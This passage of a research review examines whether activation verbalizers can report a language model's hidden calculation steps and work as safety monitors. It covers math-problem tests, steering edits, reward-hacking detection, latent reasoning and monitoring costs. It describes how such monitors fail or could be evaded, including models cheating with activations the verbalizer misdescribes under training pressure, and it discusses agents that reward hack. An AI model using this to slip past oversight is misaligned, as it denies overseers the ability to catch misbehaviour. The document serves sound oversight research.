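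Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call the finding a landmark. They initially objected that the paper hadn't shown information entering the J-space all at once, as it seems to enter the workspace in the brain, and that 25 active concepts is a lot for a workspace. Anthropic added experiments that partly answered both objections, which concern the comparison with the brain more than the usefulness of the J-space for oversight. In their remarks on introspection, which are more relevant here, they cite the false account of addition as a sign that a model, like a person, may have only limited access to how it does things.

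In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model, so those findings aren't peculiar to Claude. But one would most expect to find thoughts in word form in a model that learned mainly from human text, whoever trained it.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that every sophisticated plan must show up in the J-space. A harmful behaviour that training rewarded often enough might become as automatic as breaking a line of text. The lens also detects only words, so it would miss a workspace in some other format. The researchers found a J-space in a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, but they don't know how early in training it forms or how it depends on a model's size and architecture.

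Their own explanation gives a reason to expect differences. If intermediate results resemble words because the model has to output words, a model that produces something else may use another format for them, and they predict that models that generate images could develop a visual component. The same reasoning applies to recurrent depth. If a model ran through its layers fifty times before writing a token, the results of its early rounds would have less need to be close to words, especially if training rewarded only the final answer. Developers could check for this by repeating the split-vector test on each new design. If swapping the J-space part no longer changed the model's answers and swapping the remainder did, a verbalizer that had worked on earlier models might be able to put little of the new model's computation into words.

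## Whether verbalizers report the steps of a calculation

Math problems are a good test of whether a verbalizer can report hidden steps, because researchers can often tell which steps would lead to a model's answer even when it answers immediately and writes down none of its working. Oak Hu and Greenblatt used such problems for the most direct test so far, in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (June 2026). For the public NLAs they tried, they answered "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

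### Nine hundred problems and no room for working

Hu and Greenblatt used 907 easy competition problems, about two thirds of them for American middle-school students and the rest for Hungarian high-school students. They put ten in the prompt as examples, each followed immediately by its answer, and tested the models on the other 897. The prompt also stated each problem five times, because repetition helps models a little when they can't write out steps. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

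For each problem, the researchers took the activation at the last token before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the layers, and gave it to the model's NLA. They did not give the verbalizer the problem or the answer. They chose the last token because most of the relevant computation seemed to happen there. It made fairly little difference when they blocked that token from using the later layers' output at the tokens between the problem and the end of the prompt.

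Most of the problems were too hard for the models to solve this way. Gemma got 15% right and Llama got 18%. A model that can't solve a problem may guess, which leaves no reasoning for a verbalizer to report, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of these right.

### What counted as reporting a step

Graders judged each explanation on seven points. Two were whether it gave the correct answer and whether it restated the problem accurately. The other five concern the model's reasoning more directly:

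- Output: does the explanation predict the answer the model gave?
- Method: does it indicate how the model tried to solve the problem?
- Values: does it give the intermediate results the model computed?
- Coherence: does it contain reasoning that leads to the model's answer?
- Mistake: if the answer was wrong, does it indicate the error that caused it?

An explanation failed on that point if it contained nothing relevant or only noise. Otherwise it received one of three grades. For output, the grade was "ambiguous" if the model's answer appeared somewhere in the explanation, "lax" if a reader could pick it out with reasonable confidence, and "strict" if there was no other candidate.

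One problem asks how many bottles of water 12 boys and 3 leaders need for a hike if each person needs 3. Gemma correctly answered 45, and its explanation included "15 × 4 = 15". The explanation received a lax grade for values because 15 is the number of people. But the equation is false, and the explanation doesn't include the step of adding 12 and 3.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 did the grading, and the researchers used the median grade. They had refined the grading instructions by comparing the model's grades with a few dozen assigned by a person. When that person later reviewed the disagreements, they moved at least partway towards the model's grade in about two thirds of them.

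The researchers measured how well the five copies agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.985 for output, about 0.7 for method and coherence, 0.59 for values and 0.52 for mistakes. The grades for output are reliable, and a simple text search for the model's answer finds nearly all the same mentions. The grades for values and mistakes depend much more on who is grading.

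To check for bias, the researchers had the explanations of wrong answers graded again, this time telling the graders that the model had answered correctly. This should not have affected whether an explanation seemed to point to the correct answer, but on five problems the grade for this rose from "ambiguous" to "lax". The graders had apparently been reluctant to credit an explanation that pointed to an answer the model didn't give.

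### More hints than explanations

The results for the 123 easiest problems were similar for Gemma and Llama:

| Content of the explanation | Gemma right (45) | Gemma wrong (78) | Llama right (45) | Llama wrong (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Makes clear which answer it will be | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hints at reasoning that could lead there | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
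| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| Hints at a mistake that could explain the answer | n/a | 6% | n/a | 3% |

The 16% in the fourth row is seven problems for each model, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 30%. The first row looks better than it is because explanations often end with a list of candidate numbers, and the right one may just be among them.

Qwen's NLA did much worse than the other two. It also did worst in a different test by Lek, Xia and colleagues, who developed Flow-NLA. They checked the claims in explanations of ordinary text and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims from Qwen's NLA, compared with 76% for each of the others.

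The explanations contained far more reasoning when the model was right, perhaps partly because wrong answers were often guesses. But the gap remained when Hu and Greenblatt took the full set of problems and looked only at cases where Gemma's explanation made its answer clear. Among these, 90% of explanations of right answers hinted at some reasoning, compared with 46% for wrong answers. About a quarter of the explanations of right answers were reasonably coherent, compared with one of the 26 for wrong answers.

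An investigator needs the opposite. She can usually work out how a model might have reached a correct answer, but she needs to know where it went wrong when it makes a mistake. Of the 763 problems that Gemma got wrong in the full set, only two had explanations that identified a mistake with reasonable confidence.

### A slope, an octagon and the number 561

One of the best explanations came from a problem that asks for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The usual method divides the change in height by the change in horizontal position:

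(−5 − 9) / (−1 − 6) = −14 / −7 = 2

Gemma answered 2. The verbalizer's explanation gave the general formula for a slope and then several possible answers, including 2, 1.5 and 14/7. The fraction 14/7 is the most informative part, because if the activation had conveyed only that the question was about a slope and that the answer was 2, the verbalizer could just as well have written 4/2 or 10/5. The fraction also appeared when the researchers stated the problem once and used different examples, and at several nearby layers, so it very probably reflects something in the activation. That could be the differences between the points' coordinates, which Gemma would have had to calculate, or the coordinates themselves, from which the verbalizer could have calculated 14/7.

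Another problem asks how many diagonals an octagon has. Each of the 8 corners connects by a diagonal to 5 others (all except itself and its two neighbours), and this counts every diagonal twice, so the answer is

8 × 5 / 2 = 20

Gemma's explanation for the number of diagonals in an octagon stated the general formula, n(n − 3)/2, and the correct answer, 20, but not the intermediate values 5 and 40. The explanation earned a lax grade for both method and coherence, but it's unclear whether Gemma used the formula. It may have memorised the answer and recalled the formula as a related fact.

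The researchers found two pieces of weak evidence that Gemma did use the formula. Gemma could calculate n(n − 3)/2 for n = 8 when they asked it directly, again without written steps. When they ran the NLA layer by layer, the formula appeared consistently from layer 38 and the answer from layer 39, so the answer didn't appear well before the formula. But one layer is a small gap, and the formula appearing first doesn't show that it led to the answer.

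The clearest account of a mistake came from a harder problem, which asks for the smallest positive integer n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, because 65 = 5 × 13 and 63 = 7 × 9. Gemma answered 561, which is the smallest Carmichael number (a composite number that passes a common test for primes). Its explanation described a question about "composite numbers with Carmichael properties" and a search for the smallest pseudoprime. Gemma had apparently confused the problem with a better-known one.

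The explanation doesn't mention 561, so a reader has to know about Carmichael numbers to make the connection. A reader who knows about them could also make the connection from the problem and the wrong answer alone. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake without seeing the explanation, and Gemma mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of the ten imitation explanations it wrote from only the problem and the answer.

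Another wrong answer may be a better example of what an investigator would want. The problem asks how many three-digit numbers have distinct prime digits in increasing order. The answer is 4, because there are four prime digits (2, 3, 5 and 7) and choosing three of them fixes the number. Gemma answered 10, and the explanation referred to the number of ways to choose 3 from 5, which is 10. If that is what Gemma did, it used the right method but counted five digits instead of four, though a teacher might well have guessed this from the answer alone. Among the 78 easy problems that Gemma got wrong, this was the only one whose explanation resembled a chain of thought.

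This is a general weakness of the examples. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the cause of each of Gemma's errors twice, once with the NLA's explanation and once without. In 61% of cases, all three judges said the two guesses were definitely the same. In those cases, either the cause was obvious without the explanation or the explanation didn't make it clear.

### What a reconstruction score can prove

Hu and Greenblatt would have liked to show without graders that an explanation contains a particular step. An NLA's reconstruction error could in principle make this possible.

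One problem asks how many cans of soup a person can buy for a dollar at 24 cents each. The researchers made variants that differed only in the price, and recorded the model's activation for each. If an explanation contains nothing about the price or anything that depends on it, the reconstruction can't track the differences between variants. It can then do no better than a fixed vector equal to the variants' average, h̄, the same kind of baseline as in the FVE:

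V = average of ‖h − h̄‖²

If the NLA's error on these variants is lower than V, its explanations must contain information about what changed. The measure is therefore the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus the FVE:

FVU = NLA error / V

An FVU below 1 would be good evidence that the explanations capture the difference. Researchers would still have to check that this information survives when another model paraphrases the explanations, in case the explanations convey it in a private code.

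The same NLA can have a good FVE on ordinary text and fail this test. Suppose its reconstruction error is 0.05 everywhere. If activations from all kinds of text have a variance of 0.25, the FVE is 1 − 0.05/0.25 = 0.80, which is as good as the best published scores. But if activations from variants of the soup problem have a variance of only 0.02, the FVU there is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. The high FVE could come entirely from recognising that the text is a school mathematics problem about money. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

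In the test, all three NLAs did worse than the fixed vector on the soup variants, and Qwen's did worse even across entirely different problems. The explanations may still have captured the price despite such a large error, because a reconstruction can be far from its target and still move in the right direction when the target moves. Gemma's reconstructions did respond to the price, Llama's perhaps did slightly, and Qwen's showed no sign of responding. An FVU above 1 therefore means only that the reconstruction score can't be used as proof. Denamganaï's finding that one false claim barely moves a reconstruction suggests a similar limit.

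#### Correcting for a constant error

In the discussion below the post, a reader suggested that a constant error might be hiding useful information. If r is the reconstruction of h and r̄ is the average reconstruction, the error splits into two parts:

average of ‖h − r‖² = ‖h̄ − r̄‖² + average of ‖(h − h̄) − (r − r̄)‖²

The first term on the right is an offset shared by all the reconstructions, perhaps because the NLA saw few prompts in this format during training. The second term measures how well the reconstructions follow the differences between activations. If the first term is 0.8V and the second is 0.6V, the FVU is 1.4, even though the reconstructions explain 40% of the differences.

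This accounted for much of Qwen's poor result. Even on the 39 easy problems that Qwen solved, only 10 of the reconstructions had beaten the fixed vector. After a correction that moved the average reconstruction onto the average activation, more than three quarters of the reconstructions for the 123 easiest problems beat the fixed vector. So Qwen's NLA distinguishes between problems better than its raw score suggests. But telling a problem about an octagon from one about soup requires much less detail than reporting a calculation, and the correction doesn't show that the NLA captured any of the numbers.

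### Steps invented from the problem and the answer

The three NLAs sometimes produced plausible steps, but these might not have come from the target model's calculation. Suppose the verbalizer can decode from the activation that the problem is about the diagonals of an octagon and that the answer is probably 20. The verbalizer is a language model that has learned the formula, so it can fill in the method, and the result would look the same as a true report.

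To test this, Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake explanations. Sonnet saw the text of each problem and ten examples of an NLA's style, but no activations. The researchers then ran the fakes through the reconstructor. A single fake usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real explanation, but the best of ten fakes for the same problem could do as well.

Picking the best of ten fakes uses the activation, which gives the fakes some help, but the choice can add at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the activation. If the real explanations had contained several intermediate values that Sonnet couldn't guess, and the reconstructor had used them, ten attempts should not have been enough. The reconstruction score therefore gives no reason to think the real explanations contained more than a reader could infer from the problem. This doesn't show that the real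 steps were invented, since Sonnet may have guessed steps that the target model really took. The result is also weak evidence against a private code, because Sonnet wouldn't have had access to the code.

The reported steps appeared mostly with correct answers. This also fits the idea that the steps were invented, because it's easier to make up a path to a correct answer than to an incorrect one. However, true reports would show a similar pattern if the models had reasoned their way to the correct answers and guessed the others.

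The best argument that the verbalizers didn't invent the intermediate values is that their explanations recovered the problems so poorly. For the soup problem, which all three models solved, Gemma's explanation described dividing a dollar by 25 cents to find how many "quarter-cent candies" someone could buy. Llama's involved the price of copper and dividing 166 by 4. Qwen's included "24 ÷ 5 = 4 coins" and some boxes of books. If a verbalizer can't restate a problem, it seems less likely to have solved it, which suggests that the correct intermediate values in other explanations came from the activation. But Hu and Greenblatt point out that the verbalizer may recover more of a problem than it writes down, since it has limited space.

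The 25 cents in the explanation for Gemma shows how hard these explanations are to interpret. An overseer could take it as a sign that Gemma rounded 24 up to 25, a sensible shortcut that gives the right answer. The verbalizer could equally have misread the price, or replaced an unusual number with one that often appears with a dollar.

The verbalizer may also have done the arithmetic itself in a separate experiment with Qwen's NLA on products such as 7 × 24. The verbalizer can easily do this multiplication, so finding the product in an explanation doesn't show that the target model had already computed it at that layer.

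### Correcting a mistake by editing its explanation

If an explanation identifies the mistake behind a wrong answer, editing out the mistake and steering the model with the change should correct the answer. Hu and Greenblatt tried this on the Carmichael problem. They replaced the explanation's references to pseudoprimes and Carmichael properties with references to powers of two that have composite neighbours, then added the difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original explanations to Gemma's activation. Gemma's answer changed from 561 to 6.

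This is weaker evidence than it looks that the explanation had found the real cause, because vectors the researchers had made in the same way for other problems also corrected the Carmichael problem 17% of the time. A vector for some other mistake would not be expected to remove a confusion about Carmichael numbers.

They then tested 65 of the more promising cases, including the highest-scoring explanations of mistakes and some that mentioned an irrelevant idea that was easy to edit out, such as the golden ratio. The edit made for each problem corrected 11 of the 65, while an edit taken at random from another problem corrected 10.

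The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they don't seem to share a general push away from mistakes. The researchers think almost any disturbance of the activation was often enough to make Gemma answer correctly. In some of these cases, the right answer may already have been a close second, so a small change could put it first. Whatever the reason, the successful edits are not evidence that the explanations were true. By contrast, in the steering experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues with odd and even numbers, a random vector had less effect than the edited explanation.

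Editing worked even less well in the other case where the graders found a clear mistake. The problem asks for the largest integer x for which (12 − x) ÷ 3x is a non-negative integer. The answer is 12, which gives 0, but Gemma answered 4. The explanation suggested that Gemma was solving for the largest x for which 3x divides 12. Editing the explanation changed the first digit of Gemma's answer, but the full answer was still wrong. With Llama, steering on the ten best cases sometimes changed the answer but never to the correct one. Llama seems to handle up to three digits as one token, while Gemma handles each digit separately, which might explain part of the difference.

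### Better-looking steps from an activation oracle

Hu and Greenblatt also tested the public activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. They had the model write a row of x's where its reasoning would normally go and then answer immediately. They gave the oracle the activations from the row of x's up to the token before the answer, with the request "What is the model computing? Show each step." Similar requests worked much worse.

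The oracle's answers were less noisy than the NLAs' explanations, and somewhat more of them earned a clear grade. Some looked excellent. One problem asks in how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The model correctly answered 105, and the oracle described the number of ways to divide eight people into four couples:

8! / (2⁴ × 4!) = 40,320 / 384 = 105

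It even explained the division, saying that neither the order within each couple nor the order of the couples matters. It described a group of people instead of the octopus, but the calculation is correct for the problem.

Other descriptions were just as fluent but wrong. One problem asks how long a bucket holding 10 gallons of water takes to empty if it loses 2 gallons every 10 minutes. The model correctly answered 50 minutes, while the oracle described filling 4 litres at 2 litres per 10 minutes. In another problem, 128 students form teams of at most eight, so there must be at least 16 teams. The oracle divided 32 people into groups of eight and got 4. The graders gave this answer the top grade for coherence, although it solves a different problem. None of the five copies of the grader had reasoned before grading it. All five skipped reasoning on about 15% of the problems for the oracle,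 compared with 2–3% for the Gemma and Llama NLAs, so the grades for the oracle are less reliable.

The most worrying result came when the researchers also gave the oracle the activations from the text of the problem. The oracle then reliably wrote good solutions that ended in the correct answer, but it seemed to do so just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong. In those cases it can't have been reporting the model's steps, and had probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself. An overseer who relied on the oracle would see sound reasoning even when the model's answer was badly wrong.

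*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a simpler arithmetic test with the oracle for Qwen3-32B. The target model had to give the result of an expression without writing any steps, and the oracle had to predict that result. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", whether the true result was 138 or −8,369, and even when the problem was 1 + 1. The right number may have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but the researchers didn't check this rigorously.

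The researchers also tested whether an oracle's answers would reflect changes to the target model's written working. In one example, the model checked that 17 × 23 is 391 by calculating (20 − 3)(20 + 3) = 400 − 9. They rewrote the check to cover only the last digit, then gave the oracle activations from the same few words after the check as before. The oracle's answer correctly changed from algebraic identities to doubts about the other digits. Across 15 such edits, the answer changed correctly 8 times. But in all eight cases the oracle repeated a keyword from the text just before the activations it received, so it may only have been recovering nearby words.

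### Weak models and undecided answers

Hu and Greenblatt's test may be unfair to verbalizers. Gemma and Llama got most of even the easiest problems wrong, so they may have done little hidden reasoning to report. The researchers also read only one layer at a time, and the steps may have been spread over several.

Gemma may not have computed its answer by that layer either. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the first token of the answer. At the last layer, the probes were right about 80% of the time. At the layer the NLA reads, they did no better than always guessing "1", which is right 35% of the time. If Gemma hadn't yet computed its answer there, even a perfect explanation of that layer's activations couldn't have included it.

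But the probes also make the NLA's successes harder to explain. Gemma's explanations mentioned the answer for 84% of the easy problems it solved and made it clear for 42%. If the answer wasn't in the activation yet, the verbalizer must have finished the calculation itself. The researchers had little data to train the probes, though, so the answer may have been there in a form the probes couldn't learn to detect.

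Hu and Greenblatt still consider NLAs one of the most promising interpretability methods. They think better reconstruction might be enough to fix some of these failures, perhaps with NLAs that read several layers or tokens. They want to know whether NLAs for frontier models can get an FVU below 1 on variants of a single problem.

The closest follow-up, by Bazzani and Mossing, also used a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They adapted the test to 4,913 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and again took the activation just before the model gave an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the NLA's explanation described a way the model could plausibly have solved the problem.

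This test is more lenient. The judge knew the problem and the model's answer, and a problem counted as a success if any of five explanations passed. If each explanation independently had a 20% chance of passing, the score would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The judge also looked only for a plausible method, which a verbalizer could supply by guessing the problem. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing NLAs than for deciding whether any of them reports real steps.

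The comparison doesn't suggest that better reconstruction will be enough to make verbalizers report the steps. MATH was one of the tests on which longer training lowered the score. It rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that describing how a problem is solved may not help much in rebuilding the activation, so longer training replaces that description with details that help more. On most of their tests, an NLA that read 28 layers at once did about as well as one that read a single layer, or better. But they still trained it to rebuild only one of those layers, so training did little to reward describing a step that was visible only in the others.

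## Whether verbalization could serve as a working monitor

An investigator can use a tool that usually misses a model's mistake, because she chooses the transcripts and checks what it finds. A monitor has to work on traffic that nobody has looked at. It must catch most misbehaviour without raising more false alarms than staff can follow up, and use little enough compute to run all the time. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, which was useful for an audit but would be a poor detection rate for a monitor.

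A monitor that reads a chain of thought also gets all the written reasoning at once and in order, which an NLA's separate descriptions don't provide.

According to Denamganaï, a monitor with access to activations can outperform one that reads the conversation perfectly only on claims that the conversation leaves open, such as what the model intends. A monitor that sees only activations may do worse on claims that the conversation settles, since an activation needn't record every detail. So a verbalizer makes more sense as an addition to the transcript than as a replacement, and a fair test uses a question that the transcript doesn't answer.

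### Reading the activations of the monitor

One team applied NLAs to the monitor instead of the model being monitored. The monitors, open Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, read records of stronger agents doing coding tasks. Some of the agents had reward hacked, meaning that they got a good score without doing the task as intended. In some records, the agent's incriminating statements had been rewritten or its commentary removed. The team suspected that a weak monitor might detect a hack internally but still give the wrong verdict, and that an NLA could recover what it had detected.

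The NLA's explanations from eight evenly spaced points in each record improved on the monitor's verdict in only one of three collections. They mostly described the kind of text at each point. For one task, the explanations for a hacking run and an honest run were nearly the same, and both described command-line output. The explanations were more useful when the monitor was asked whether the agent had reward hacked and the NLA was run on its one-word answer. A simple classifier based on the words in these explanations did better than the verdict on most of the data.

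But a similar classifier recovered more of the missed hacks from the monitor's own chain of thought, and a probe did best overall. The NLA caught some cases that the chain of thought missed, though the reverse was more common.

These classifiers needed labelled examples, which removes some of the appeal of plain-English explanations. Without such training, a small language model reading the explanations from the evenly spaced points did about as well as chance, although larger models did better. The experiment also measured what a monitor detected in another model's work. Applying an NLA to the agent itself might reveal more about the agent's intentions, but that would have required NLAs for much more capable models.

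### Whether an influence changed the answer

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested whether pressure changed a model's answer. A single transcript can't settle this, because a model that agrees with a user's stated opinion may have held that view anyway. Sood asked a small Qwen model and a small Gemma model the same questions with and without some pressure, such as a claim that most people in a survey had chosen option C. Sood counted an answer as swayed if it changed to the option the pressure favoured.

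The NLA read the last token of the prompt that contained the pressure. Sood then used a word-based classifier to predict three facts from the explanation, and scored it by AUROC. This is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On survey questions, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for the model's answer and at least 0.81 for the direction of the pressure, but only 0.58–0.60 for whether the pressure had changed the answer. In the two cases Sood examined further, the answer alone predicted that about as well.

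The activations contained information that the explanations left out. For pressure from a supposed majority, a linear probe on the activations scored 0.86, while the explanations scored 0.58. The gap was smaller for pressure from a user's stated opinion, where the probe scored 0.68 and the explanations 0.60. The explanations scored much higher, 0.83–0.92, on a second dataset, but that dataset contained only 32 distinct claims, so the classifier may have benefited from repeated wording.

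Sood also added a sentence to explanations, stating either that the model had been swayed or that it hadn't. The true sentence improved the reconstruction no more than the false one, so NLA training probably doesn't reward a verbalizer for reporting whether the model was swayed. Sood warns against using the results to rank monitors, since a probe trained on exactly this question should do best. But the results do show a problem for monitoring, because an overseer would learn from the explanations that the model was under pressure and what it answered, both of which are already in the transcript.

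Sood also tested the language models that would have to read explanations automatically. Sood put a distinctive word into every explanation of a swayed answer and no others, then asked a judge to pick the swayed case from each pair. The judge was right 43.0% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor built this way could therefore miss a clear signal even if the verbalizer reported it.

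### Models that reason in vectors

Verbalizers would matter most for a model that writes no chain of thought. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that write their steps with models that replace them with a few vectors, each fed back in as the next input. All were versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The researchers added a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", to mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions. A monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's answer, without seeing what the model answered when there was no hint.

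The hints gave the correct answer, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by noticing a wrong one. Some of the models ignored hints, so the researchers fine-tuned all of them to rely on hints to varying degrees. They also trained the monitors in the table below on labelled examples. The scores are approximate averages, and the latent columns are for a design called CODI:

| What the monitor reads | Written steps, maths | Latent steps, maths | Written steps, questions | Latent steps, questions |
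|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model wrote | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Latent steps put into words with the logit lens | n/a | 0.89 | n/a | 0.77 |
| Activations at the answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

On mathematics questions, putting the vectors into words recovered most of the performance the monitor lost without the written steps. Those steps had helped because they often contradicted the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, the last calculation disagreed with the answer 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On the general-knowledge questions, it was easier to give plausible reasoning for any answer, so contradictions were rarer, and neither written steps nor verbalized vectors helped much. When the researchers created contradictions by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the score for written steps rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

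A second latent design came with a decoder trained to turn each vector back into a written step. The decoder did no better than the logit lens on mathematics (0.83 against 0.89), and on general-knowledge questions it wrote a useless phrase beginning with "People" at every step. Even the probe for CODI, which had direct access to activations, fell from 0.91 to 0.74 on another set of questions.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to activations matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. That's encouraging, but hint-following is easy to detect because it leaves a trace at the answer, so a monitor doesn't need to follow any of the reasoning. The latent models had also learned to imitate short written solutions, and a model that developed its own latent reasoning might not do this.

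The researchers didn't test recurrent depth, which Astra reportedly uses. If a model with recurrent depth passes through layer 30 four times, that layer produces four activations per token, and a verbalizer trained on the first might misread the fourth. An NLA's warm start also relies on summaries of the text up to the activation. That text is the same for all four passes, so the verbalizer can't learn from the summaries what changed between passes.

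### What calibration can guarantee

A monitor should also have a known error rate. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a small reader that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing a description. In one task, it predicted which of four candidate answers a latent-reasoning version of GPT-2 would give. It was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a verbalizer with 1.7 billion parameters, and used 648 times less computation.

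The researchers calibrate the reader with a method called conformal prediction. They run it on cases where they know the right answer a, and for each they record how much probability it failed to give that answer:

S = 1 − p(a)

They sort these scores and choose a cutoff. With 99 cases and a target of being right 90% of the time, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the reader lists every candidate whose score is at or below the cutoff. The list then contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, however good or bad the reader is, but a bad reader needs longer lists. In the GPT-2 test, the lists contained the right answer 91.6% of the time and had 1.49 candidates on average.

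The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. It holds only on average, so a reader could meet it while failing on nearly all cases of a rare and dangerous kind. It also no longer applies when the model or its tasks change, although coverage stayed within five percentage points of 90% in the 32 shifted settings that Wang and colleagues tried.

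The researchers used the same approach for alarms. In an artificial setup, one model passed its internal state to another and also stated publicly what it knew. The reader checked whether the two agreed. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the reader caught 93.1% of cases where the researchers had substituted a different message. The guarantee applies to false alarms, not misses. It also doesn't cover messages deliberately altered to pass the check, and the check often failed on those.

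Calibration requires cases with known answers, which is a serious obstacle for NLAs. Researchers can see what answer a model eventually gives, but they can't check whether it suspected a test. They could more easily calibrate the false-alarm rate, using transcripts they have good reason to think are innocent. A deployed monitor would also need one cutoff for all conversations. Denamganaï compared true and false accounts within single conversations, so the results don't show whether one cutoff would work across many.

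The same reader predicted fairly well which problems the GPT-2 model would solve, with an AUROC of 0.82–0.86. But among slightly different attempts at the same problem, its predictions were almost unrelated to which attempts were likely to succeed. It seems to have learned mostly which problems are hard. A monitor for misbehaviour could similarly score well by learning which situations make cheating likely, without learning to tell whether the model is cheating.

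### The cost of reading every token

Suppose a model gives a 1,000-token answer and a verbalizer writes 200 tokens about each activation at one layer. The verbalizer has to generate

1,000 × 200 = 200,000 tokens

to explain that answer. Three layers would take 600,000 tokens. A layer that a looped model used fifty times would take 10 million. By comparison, a monitor that reads a 1,000-token chain of thought takes in 1,000 tokens and writes a short verdict. Some other system also has to read everything the verbalizer writes.

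The Claude NLAs generate about 500 tokens per explanation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open NLAs generate about 130 tokens per activation.

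Sampling is the obvious way to save. Explaining 50 of the 1,000 tokens cuts the cost to 10,000 generated tokens, which is still ten times the length of the answer. A random sample of 5% can easily miss something brief, though. If the evidence appears at k tokens, the chance of missing all of them is about

0.95ᵏ

which is 60% for 10 tokens and 8% for 50.

An overseer can get more from a limited number of explanations by choosing which token positions to explain. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations and trained a simple ranker to predict which positions would be informative, using only a token's place in the chat and whose turn it was in. With 5% of positions, the ranker achieved 99.5% of the success rate of explaining every position in tests with planted instructions, and 95.8% in tests with hidden words. Random sampling achieved 76.1% and 59.4%. The ranker's figure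 fell to 81.3% on transcripts of lying, where the evidence was more spread out.

These figures are probably too optimistic for a monitor. The ranker trained on labelled explanations for the same type of threat, and the typical transcript had between 74 and 264 tokens, far fewer than an agent produces in an afternoon. "Success" meant getting at least one explanation about the threat, which doesn't distinguish transcripts where the model misbehaved from those where it didn't. In one dataset, a model protecting an access code as instructed also produced such explanations. When Torrielli and colleagues required three relevant explanations instead of one, as someone might to check that a claim recurs, the success rates fell from 99.5% to 78.5% and from 95.8% to 56.8%.

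Reading more tokens also causes more false alarms if one suspicious explanation is enough to trigger an alarm. If one in 5,000 explanations falsely mentions cheating, about 1% of innocent answers would set off an alarm with 50 explanations per answer, and about 18% with 1,000. A developer could require several suspicious explanations, but would then miss misbehaviour that shows up in only one.

A probe can check every token with little compute and trigger the verbalizer when it flags something. If it sends 1% of answers to the verbalizer for full explanation, the average falls from 200,000 generated tokens per answer to 2,000. Anthropic used probes in much this way to select transcripts for its NLA. But the verbalizer can then catch only what the probe has flagged. If the probe flags 80% of bad cases and the verbalizer identifies 70% of those, the combination catches 56%. The developer also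 has to choose in advance what the probe detects, which gives up most of the advantage of open-ended explanations. Sending the verbalizer a few randomly chosen answers as well would keep some of that advantage.

Developers also have to keep the verbalizer up to date. An NLA is trained for one model, and training another for each new version would be expensive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, and that reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model tested.

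Torrielli and colleagues found support for this when they fine-tuned models to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" and used the existing verbalizers unchanged. Where the text was identical for all three versions of a model, explanations contained the right word at 12–25% of positions and a word that belonged to another version at no more than 2.8%. The words can't have come from the text, so this is also some of the better evidence that NLAs convey information an overseer couldn't get by reading the text. A new base model would still need a new NLA.

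### Training against a verbalizer

A developer who trusted a verbalizer might train with it, penalising a model whenever an explanation of its activations mentions cheating. The model could avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating with activations that the verbalizer describes as something else, and the training would reward both equally. Developers face the same problem when they penalise a chain of thought. Choosing the version of a model whose explanations mention cheating least would apply the same pressure more weakly. Many explanations are also false, so the training would penalise some innocent behaviour.

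The team that tested NLAs on monitors suspects that activations are harder to fake than text, because a model generally has to represent what it is doing in order to do it. That seems right, but the verbalizer may not put that representation into words. A better reason for optimism is that the verbalizer is separate from the model. If the model's activations drift, a developer can train a new verbalizer, but nobody can recover reasoning that a model has stopped writing down. Another reason is that NLAs take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running one on every token of a reinforcement learning run is infeasible, so developers are less likely to do it by accident than to show a grader the chain of thought.

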